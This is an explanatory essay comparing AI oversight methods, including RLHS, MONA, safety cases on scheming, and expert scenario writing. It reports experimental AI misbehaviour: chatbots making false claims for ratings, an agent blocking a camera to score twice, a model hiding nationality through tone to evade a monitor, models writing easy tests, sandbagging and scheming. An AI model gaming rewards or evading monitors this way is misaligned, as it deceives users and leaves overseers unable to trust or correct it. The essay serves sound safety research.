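All the training preferences came from a language model simulating a customer, so Liang and colleagues tested whether people would agree with it. They had 30 people judge each of 10 scenarios from the training data. The majority preferred the same shop as the simulated customer in all 10, and the simulated customer's actions matched people's 95% of the time. These results are encouraging, but 10 matches out of 10 would still occur about 5% of the time if the true rate of agreement were only 74%. A majority vote also doesn't show how much the 30 people disagreed with each other.

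Simulated users do less well at reproducing one person's preferences. *TellOnce* (2026) compared simulated corrections of coding agents with those that five AI researchers had made. In 357 cases where a researcher had corrected the agent, the simulated user identified the preference behind the correction 66.8% of the time.

Liang and colleagues also had 200 people each shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

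| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings of the two chatbots were almost identical, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, people's first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well they actually did.

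But even for the second rating, participants judged a described outcome. They didn't receive a television and only read whether it had the feature they had been told to want. That was enough because this one fact determined whether the purchase was a mistake. If raters learned from a simulation that a tenth of humanity had died, they would still have to judge how bad that was, and they would face the same difficulties as people in the oil-spill and extinction surveys.

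The shop was also an easy test for a world model, because a rater could have caught the false claim about whether the television had 8K by checking the product sheet, without simulating anything. Predicting what happens after people follow medical or political advice is much harder, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not capture complex chains of cause and effect.

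In one failure case from the RLHS paper, the rater saw only part of the outcome. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. One for $950 and another for $770 had them, but the chatbot trained with RLHS claimed that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it and confirmed that its racks were adjustable, but never learned that the cheaper one had them too. By the paper's rule, the utility was 0.81 instead of 1. Overpaying by $180 is a small harm, but this kind of feedback would also miss a large harm if the simulation left it out.

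Ordinary training still has the problem RLHS was designed to solve. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and wellbeing, argues that preference labels from a single session favor agreement and reassurance over what helps people in the long run. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) similarly criticizes methods that rely on written principles, because these methods also usually judge one output at a time.

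### How MONA works

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind were concerned that an AI system acting over many steps could use early steps to make a bad result look good later. They call this multi-step reward hacking, meaning that the system needs at least two steps to get the undeserved reward. A chatbot that wins a high rating with one false claim is reward hacking in a single step.

Ordinary reinforcement learning makes multi-step hacks possible because it chooses actions for the sum of present and future rewards. If an early action leads to a high reward later, training reinforces that action as well. MONA instead trains the system to choose, in each state s, the action a that maximizes

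r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. The approval is an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, and the overseer makes it without seeing what the action leads to. The optimization is "myopic" because no later reward can reinforce an earlier step. Any long-term planning has to come from the overseer's approval.

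In Camera Dropbox, the simplest of the three tests, an agent on a small grid earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The designers want it to push in one box, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent blocks the camera, it can score twice. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces blocking the camera because it leads to almost 2 points instead of almost 1. With MONA, blocking the camera loses the agent 0.01 points like any other step, and the points from the second box don't offset that loss. The researchers calculated the approval from the intended behavior, so it encourages the agent to push a box straight to the hole.

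The other two tests used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, that acted in two steps.

| Test | What the system learned with ordinary training | What it learned with MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | To write easy tests that poor code could pass | To write better tests, and code that did better on hidden tests |
| Summarize a loan application, then decide from the summary | To hint at the applicant's nationality and use the hint | To decide about as well as possible without nationality |
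| Camera Dropbox | To block the camera and score twice | To score with one box |

In the loan test, the researchers made nationality a perfect predictor of the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, which the monitor almost never detected. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably, but said that an English teacher with the same income and expenses had "very little disposable income".

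Both methods received the same scores in these tests, so the results differed only because MONA did not let later rewards reinforce earlier steps. This is good evidence for the mechanism but little evidence about human foresight, because a language model graded the tests and monitored the summaries, and a calculation supplied the approval in Camera Dropbox.

### Approval with errors in it

Real overseers make mistakes, so Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval in Camera Dropbox. An agent that optimized only one step at a time completed the task less reliably as the noise increased. Letting it optimize several steps ahead restored good performance, and even with a lot of noise, there was a range of horizons over which it did the task without blocking the camera. When it optimized further ahead than that, it blocked the camera again.

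As in the DROPJ experiment, random errors are a milder test than a danger that everyone overlooks. Looking a few steps further ahead would reveal such a danger only if the harm showed up in the immediate rewards within those steps.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the ideal approval with approval from trained models. The table combines his best run with the original team's published data.

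| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The learned approval may look perfectly safe only because the agent, which rarely completes the task, has not learned enough to exploit it. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and attributes the poor performance to too little optimization. A longer run is needed to show whether the hacking would return.

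His method also requires someone to have recognized the hack beforehand. One model predicts the probability of intended behavior, another the probability of hacking, and the approval is the difference. Researchers can label a blocked camera in many harmless games, but they have no examples of a disaster that nobody has thought of.

### What MONA gives up

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA has drawbacks, including worse performance. In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo made a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it. MONA therefore prevents a system from learning most of the good strategies that people don't understand, along with the harmful ones. For this reason, the researchers did not recommend it for the AI systems of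 early 2025, whose mistakes they considered limited and usually detectable.

Another limitation is that MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming test, for example, a model could write code that recognizes each test question and prints the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the incentive to influence later states and rewards, but the incentive to win the overseer's immediate approval remains. A shopping chatbot trained with MONA could therefore learn the same false claims about 8K, because giving a persuasive answer takes only one step.

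MONA also does not guarantee that a system will avoid multi-step hacks. The system might take the preparatory step of a hack because that step looks good on its own, and then find the rest easy. Other parts of its training might also have given it goals that lead it to plan further ahead than MONA rewards.

### Whether the two methods conflict

Farquhar and colleagues criticize RLHS directly, arguing that showing raters simulated outcomes may stop flattery but encourages multi-step hacks. They argue that foresight feedback will be safer for future systems with superhuman abilities. They would deal with single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving raters tools to help them check answers.

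The evidence comes from a variation on the loan test. A fixed copy of the decision-making model read each summary and decided on the loan, and the resulting reward replaced an overseer's judgment of the summary as the approval signal. Training was still myopic, but the model again learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, because the fixed copy used the hint to make decisions that earned a high reward.

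They rank the possible sources of approval from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task personally and asks whether the action would help | Rejects any plan the overseer could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the AI system continues | Still depends on what the overseer can foresee |
| Relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without noticing that it is undeserved |
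| Finishes the task personally in a simulator | The system can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the AI system finish the task in a simulator | Almost the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Lets the AI system finish the task in reality | Identical to ordinary reinforcement learning |

RLHS is most like finishing the task personally in a simulator, because a simulated customer acts on the advice and then sees the result. The chatbot cannot change the simulated facts about a television, but it can influence which one the customer buys. In the dishwasher case, it steered the customer to a product that looked satisfactory only because the customer did not see the cheaper one.

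The two sets of experiments are still compatible, because the errors had different sources. In the shop, customers predicted the outcome badly, but the check on the outcome was correct, since a television without 8K did fail the requirement. Showing customers the outcome therefore removed the error. In the loan test, the outcome measure was faulty because it gave a high reward for decisions based on nationality, so making the approval depend on that outcome brought the error back.

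Both teams want a signal that the system in training can't influence. In RLHS, Liang and colleagues get it from a world model that doesn't see the conversation, and in MONA, Farquhar and colleagues get it from a prediction that doesn't depend on the outcome. RLHS makes sense if people can recognize a good outcome but can't predict it, as may be the case with an adviser that recommends televisions. MONA makes more sense if a system could arrange outcomes that only look good to people, for example by altering the records of its own performance. An agent that both persuades people and alters records would need protection against both problems, and neither paper tests a combination of the two methods.

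### Simulating an irreversible catastrophe

Developers who want hindsight feedback on ordinary products can wait for real outcomes. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts several kinds of later user behavior over different periods. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes asking users for their judgments again as the consequences unfold. Both approaches avoid the errors of a simulator, but neither can be used for a disaster that must not happen even once, so RLHS needs a simulator that includes the disaster.

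Simulators of ordinary events are now quite good. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that a language model can imitate computer terminals, search engines and software projects well enough to train agents. In *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a video model only on successful robot movements, and it still generated realistic failures, such as an arm stopping short of its target. But the collapse of a power grid or a global food shortage differs from normal operation much more than a missed grasp differs from a successful one.

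*Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) argues that researchers must validate a simulator for the specific question they use it to answer, and notes that regulators accepted a well-known diabetes simulator only for a restricted purpose. By this standard, a simulator that accurately predicts ordinary weeks at a chemical plant would still need separate validation for explosions. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that forcing AI agents to simulate the future sometimes lowered their performance, and warns that people may trust such simulations too much.

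Liang and colleagues reply that an imperfect world model is still useful because its errors do not depend on what the AI system tells the user, so the system has no incentive to distort them. In the shop, even the chatbot's own small model was good enough. But training can still favor advice whose harm the world model leaves out, such as a shortcut at the chemical plant that risks a gas release the simulation does not include.

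Using one AI model as both simulator and rater makes this worse, because the rater will probably overlook the same dangers the simulator missed. *ResidencyRL* (2026), which trains medical AI on simulated consultations, concludes that evidence from real clinical practice is still needed to keep a system and its automated judge from developing the same blind spots. Nobody can collect such evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened.

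A simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps changes the difference in utility between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible rewards in a single step. With γ = 0.99 and a range of 1, about 690 steps are enough to keep this error below 0.1. If the worst outcome is so bad that the range is a million, about 2,060 steps are enough. That seems surprisingly few, but it is partly because of the discounting, which shrinks a harm at step 2,060 to about a billionth of its size. The limit also doesn't cover mistakes in the simulation itself.

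Even a perfect simulator would not solve the problem of rare disasters. Suppose one piece of advice turns out slightly better than another 99.9% of the time but destroys a city the other 0.1%. If raters see one simulated outcome for each and always pick the better outcome, they will prefer the risky advice in 99.9% of comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry reward model with β = 1 will score it about 6.9 points higher. This gap would be the same if the risk were only a broken window, because each comparison records only which outcome was better.

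If risky advice had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, there would be a 99% chance that none of 10,000 simulations would show it. Developers could deliberately simulate the disaster and tell raters how likely it is. But then the raters would have to weigh a small probability against an enormous harm, a judgment that simulating the outcome would otherwise spare them.

### Approving steps toward an irreversible catastrophe

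MONA doesn't need a simulator, but its overseer must foresee the disaster or reject plans they don't understand. Suppose an agent at the chemical plant could switch off a gas sensor one day and run the plant too hard the next, when no alarm would sound. Ordinary training could teach it this plan, because the extra output would reinforce switching off the sensor. MONA would not, unless the overseer saw some other reason to switch it off. But if the danger comes from a maintenance shortcut that looks sensible, an overseer who has never thought of a gas release will approve the shortcut, and training will reinforce it.

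The overseer can spend a lot of time on each judgment. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that training could use forecasting tournaments or whole research projects as sources of approval. Some of these would be better than one person for finding unlisted scenarios. But the overseer would have to ask the forecasters or researchers whether people would want the result. A prediction market on the reward from loan decisions might give a high price to a summary with a hidden hint because the hint raises the reward.

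Each step must also be small enough that it can't cause the disaster by itself. Farquhar and colleagues say this could severely constrain a system with strongly superhuman abilities, and that nobody knows how small the steps would have to be. Even if a developer divides a month of plant management into single instructions, an instruction to open one valve could release the gas, and the overseer would have to recognize the danger before approving it.

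Overseers could avoid some dangers that nobody has listed by rejecting every plan they don't understand. Whether this is worth the lost performance depends on the stakes. If a plan gains 10 units when it works and loses 10,000 when it fails, rejecting it is better whenever the chance of failure is above about 0.1%. An overseer can rarely estimate such a small chance for a plan they don't understand, so they have to reject all such plans, including many good ones.

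The rule also requires overseers to know when they don't understand. The FAA's analysts judged suicide hijacking unlikely because they had a clear explanation of what hijackers wanted. An overseer whose explanation was just as clear and just as mistaken would approve a dangerous plan without sensing any risk.

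## Using expert foresight to certify AI systems

MONA's overseer judges a system's plans one step at a time. Before releasing a system, a developer has to judge it as a whole, and no test can include the catastrophe itself. Some developers therefore write a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Operators in aviation, rail and nuclear energy have long relied on safety cases. For an AI system, the evidence includes test results and experts' judgments of what the system would need in order to do great harm.

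### DeepMind's argument about scheming

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that dealt with scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Proving that a model has no such aims is very hard, so they argued that this model could not cause severe harm even if it had them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, with six reviewers working about one day a week for three months.

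The argument has two main steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI would need two abilities. One is stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans. The other is basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about itself and its surroundings and using them to get things done.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The first step rests on expert judgment. The second combines test results with judgments about what the tests mean.

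| Claim | Support that DeepMind offered | Type of evidence | Reviewers' assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm requires basic situational awareness | "Expert consensus" | Judgment | Not established |
| Severe harm requires top human-level stealth | "Threat modelling and examples" | Judgment | Not established |
| The stealth tests reflect real scheming | The tests themselves | Judgment | Moderate support |
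| The model does worse than people on the stealth tests | Test results | Measurement | Moderate support |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic awareness | The tests themselves | Judgment | Weak support |
| The model fails the awareness tests | Test results | Measurement | Moderate support |

For the claims about tests, the reviewers asked whether the evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. Overall, they found only weak support for the conclusion that the model lacked the stealth or awareness that would matter in real use. Nine of the eleven awareness tests checked much the same thing, whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. The tests also mostly examined the model by itself, whereas a deployed agent has tools, a memory and instructions that may supply what the model doesn't know. A model that sandbags,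 or deliberately does badly on a test, also gets the same score as one that lacks the ability.

Better tests of a model's abilities can't make up for doubt about which abilities severe harm requires. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a model lacks stealth and 90% sure that it lacks awareness. If the two judgments are independent, the developer can be 99% sure that the model lacks at least one. But if the developer is only 80% sure that severe harm requires both abilities, the argument supports just 79% confidence that the model is safe, and perfect tests would raise this only to 80%.

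### The experts and the employees

DeepMind cited two works for the claim that severe harm requires situational awareness. One is a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra that describes how a model might learn to deceive its overseers. Barrett and colleagues accept that it supports the claim that deliberate scheming requires some awareness, but it doesn't specify how much. The other, by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, also discusses failures that require no awareness, such as reward hacking, which DeepMind doesn't mention when citing it. Neither work is a survey of experts, so they don't establish a consensus. Even if experts agreed, they would be predicting something nobody has observed, and the 2022 forecasting tournament found no link between accuracy on short-term questions and views on long-term risk.

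The claim about stealth relies on an analogy with human employees. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so an AI system under comparable oversight would have to be as stealthy as those people to do the same. The reviewers looked for the promised threat modelling and examples but found only a short paragraph of assertion, which they called an "intuitive analogy".

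They also found counterexamples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got past the usual controls without anyone at the company needing to hide anything.

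Knight Capital's loss is a weak example because it falls below the $1 billion threshold that the reviewers chose for severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage is a better example. It was an accident, but a saboteur could have caused it with a single update that colleagues accepted, which takes much less than world-class stealth. DeepMind could reply that it had something worse in mind. In another paper, its researchers described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left it to society to decide which harms qualify. Without a threshold, nobody can say whether the CrowdStrike outage refutes the claim. Asking society to set one is also a problem, because people's answers about severity depend heavily on how the question describes the harm.

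The analogy has further weaknesses. Thousands of copies of a model can make the same mistake at once, and they can produce more work than people can check. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time.

### DeepMind's defense

Phuong and colleagues had raised many of these objections themselves. They acknowledged that an AI system might act too fast for its overseers, that companies might supervise AI less closely than staff to save money, that a model might hide its abilities in tests, and that their comparisons with human performance were few and noisy. They still expected the safety case to hold in the near future, including for immediate successors within four months.

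That is a sensible defense of a modest claim. If a model is bad at covert action, it may not matter exactly how good it would have to be before it became dangerous. Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind neither estimated the risks it had conceded nor explained why they were acceptable. They add that developers are working to improve some of the abilities that the argument depends on models lacking, because an agent that understands its situation and plans well is more useful.

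Before the review began, Phuong clarified the intended scope of the main claim. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had deliberately worded the claim broadly because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. This makes the safety case depend even more on the comparison with employees.

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it as research. They judged it as support for a deployment decision, which is a strict standard for a research paper. They praised its clarity and openness and said its gaps were typical of the field.

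The reviewers also relied on foresight. They brainstormed ways a model could cause severe harm, and nobody has tested whether these would work. But their task was easier than DeepMind's, because one convincing counterexample is enough to refute a claim that a model "could not" cause harm, while the developer has to rule out every route, including ones nobody has listed. Expert foresight is therefore more useful for challenging such a safety case than for supporting one.

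### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic makes a similar argument in its risk reports. In October 2025 it published the first, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), together with an internal review and a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In its 186-page report of August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

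Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its misalignment argument in eight claims. The first, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, resembles DeepMind's argument. The seventh, "Threat modeling is sufficient", means that Anthropic thinks it has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. No test of a model can establish this, because it is a claim about the people who listed the threats.

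The third claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely". It is supported by four weaker claims, each expressed only as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into a stronger conclusion makes sense if they are independent. Suppose someone starts with even odds, and each piece of evidence cuts the odds of hidden misalignment to a third. Four independent pieces reduce its probability to about 1%. If all four depend on one mistaken assumption, such as that models don't recognize when someone is testing them, they may be worth no more than a single piece, which would leave the probability at 25%.

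In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

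Agreement of this kind doesn't last long, because an argument that a model is safe because it can't do much must be made again for each more capable model, and will eventually be false. The review was also fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions.

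METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for the risk that AI could automate research and development. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

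METR saw much more non-public evidence for that second review. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to read it. Outsiders can't see the redacted evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgment of what it implies about a hypothetical catastrophe.

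### Writing disasters and pricing them

The reviews repeatedly found that developers' lists of scenarios might be incomplete and that nobody had quantified the remaining risks. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to work on both problems. One group writes detailed stories of catastrophes, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely and how costly each one is. This is one way to make imagination routine, as the 9/11 Commission recommended.

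They divide catastrophic events into three classes:

- observed events, which have already happened;
- imagined events, which someone has described in detail but which have not happened;
- unimagined events, which the paper labels *solus Deus scit*, Latin for "God alone knows".

An unimagined event becomes imagined when someone writes a scenario about it and observed when the disaster happens, and neither change can be reversed. In each round, an agency writes one story, and the underwriters estimate its probability and the losses it would cause. The agency then updates its estimate of the total risk, publishes the story and the figures, and starts again.

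The estimate is

expected yearly loss = Σ λξ (observed events) + Σ λξ (imagined events)

where λ is how often an event happens per year and ξ is the average loss when it does. For observed events, λ is the number of cases divided by the years of observation. For imagined events, both figures come from the underwriters. Unimagined events contribute nothing, just as the unlisted gas release at the chemical plant counted as zero.

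Carpenter and colleagues compare this with a baseline, an analyst who doesn't speculate systematically but notices each imagined event with probability π. On average, this analyst's estimate differs from theirs by

Σ (π − 1) λξ

For the gas release, λξ is 50, so an analyst with a 20% chance of thinking of it will underestimate by 40 on average.

This comparison favors speculation by design, because it measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, not against the true risk, and the model assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. If the underwriters put the gas release at 150 when the true figure is 50, they are 100 too high, while an analyst who never thought of it is only 50 too low. Carpenter and colleagues recognize this danger and discuss stories so alarming that an inflated estimate could lead a regulator to ban or delay a technology unnecessarily.

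That is their main reason for keeping the groups apart. Someone who has spent weeks working out how a disaster could happen will find it hard to say that it probably won't, while an underwriter with no stake in the story can give it a probability close to zero. The separation helps only if the underwriters are more skeptical. They still read the story, and detail makes events seem more likely even to people who didn't write it. In the formal analysis, Carpenter and colleagues assume that the underwriters' error in judging the probability shrinks as the size of the catastrophe grows. They offer no data for this, and forecasters' wide disagreement about extinction gives little reason to expect it.

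### The bomb in Atlanta

Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, American insurers already have to estimate what they would lose in hypothetical terrorist attacks. The program's 2024 request for data, which Carpenter and colleagues quote, describes a car bomb that explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The blast releases 15,000 curies of radioactive cesium-137, and a light wind from the southwest carries it about 10 kilometers across the city. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

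The request did not cover how likely the attack was, so it is a precedent for judging severity but not probability, which is the harder half of the underwriters' job. Insurers can also check their records to see which buildings and employers inside the zone hold their policies, but they have no such records for a disaster in which an AI system escapes its developers' control.

Estimating an attack's losses and estimating its probability also require different descriptions. To estimate losses, an insurer needs to know the street corner, the amount of cesium and the wind direction. But each added detail makes the exact event less probable, and the chance of a bomb at that corner at that minute is practically zero. The underwriters would have to estimate the probability of the whole class of similar attacks, and someone would first have to decide what counts as similar. Carpenter and colleagues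 leave open how much detail is enough.

The stories could be useful even without prices. Carpenter and colleagues want each one to include a point where a different action would have prevented the disaster, so readers can see where to intervene. A collection of stories would also have been a good test of DeepMind's first step, because any plausible story in which an AI system causes severe harm without stealth is evidence against that step, whatever probability an underwriter gives the story.

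### How fast imagination covers the possibilities

The model assumes that every round moves exactly one event from unimagined to imagined. It also assumes that nobody writes the same scenario twice or forgets one, and that each story contains everything the underwriters need. If there were 1,000 unimagined events, 100 rounds would cover a tenth of them. But the remaining 900 could account for nearly all of the harm, and the procedure gives no way to tell how many events remain unimagined.

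It is hard to know when to stop imagining scenarios, because in the model another round is worthwhile only if its expected benefit exceeds its cost, and that benefit depends on a scenario nobody has thought of yet. Carpenter and colleagues treat whatever remains unimagined as fixed and leave it out of the calculation. They acknowledge that writers may favor dramatic events or ones that resemble earlier disasters, and they recommend varied teams. They also warn that a team that has worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate the rest. The method covers only sudden losses, so it excludes harms that build up gradually.

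Two teams working separately could roughly estimate how many scenarios are missing. Suppose one lists 40 scenarios, the other lists 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios. If it also found half of all scenarios, there are about 100, of which the teams have listed 70 and missed about 30. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate of missing scenarios will be too low if some scenarios are easy for everyone to think of and others are hard for everyone, because the lists will then overlap too much.

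A misaligned AI system could also seek out harmful actions that people have not imagined. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private, although they would otherwise publish each story. But secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to notice what the writers had overlooked.

### AI help for human overseers

AI systems could write scenarios, review safety cases or help people check other systems' work. This helps most if people and AI make different mistakes. The 35,613 judgments that Shi and colleagues collected from 416 raters show how often their mistakes differ.

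| Who was right, without AI assistance | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Only the human committee | 12.7% |
| Only the AI model | 15.5% |
| Both | 49.8% |
| Neither | 22.0% |

Someone who always knew whether to believe the person or the AI would be right 78% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the AI alone. Pairing an AI model with a person also worked better than pairing it with a second model, because the two models' errors were more correlated (0.60) than those of a person and a model (0.41).

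In practice, the researchers captured almost none of this potential. They tried 260 setups for automatically choosing between the human answer and the AI's, using signals such as how confident each was. On average, even the best rule for each setup did 0.3 percentage points worse than using the better of the two sources alone.

People caught fewer AI errors when they were shown the AI's work. In one method, raters saw up to three candidate answers in random order, each with reasons. In the other, the AI divided the task into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about.

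| Human accuracy | Candidate answers, without and with help | Divided task, without and with help |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Assisted raters caught far fewer of the AI's errors, and catching those errors is an overseer's job. A developer who looked only at the first row would miss this and conclude that the help made little difference or was slightly useful. Assisted raters also recognized fewer unsafe plans in one set of tasks, where accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with divided tasks. Offering alternatives did not stop raters from missing errors. In a test of spotting deception, when the AI's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a candidate picked the right one. The comparisons are observational,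 so other differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the drop.

The 22% of questions that both the humans and the AI got wrong are a harder limit, because choosing between two wrong answers can't produce a right one. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on only about 13% of the questions. When the task is a yes-or-no question about whether a plan is safe, two wrong answers must match, so there is no disagreement to show that the plan needs another look.

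Shared errors may be more common for unprecedented catastrophes. Language models learn largely from what people have written, so both the model and the experts may miss a danger that nobody has described. If the AI helper is closely related to the system under review, it may also share that system's faults. Barrett and colleagues warn of a similar circularity, in which AI systems help build the monitors and tests later used to oversee AI.

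AI help is more promising for writing lists of possible accidents than for approving them. When people and an AI model each write a list, the people can keep every plausible entry from both, so nobody has to know which source to trust. If the model lists the gas release and the plant's engineers don't dismiss it, the model has helped them even if half of its other suggestions are useless. If neither list includes the release, the two may match perfectly, and an engineer could easily mistake the match for evidence that nothing is missing.
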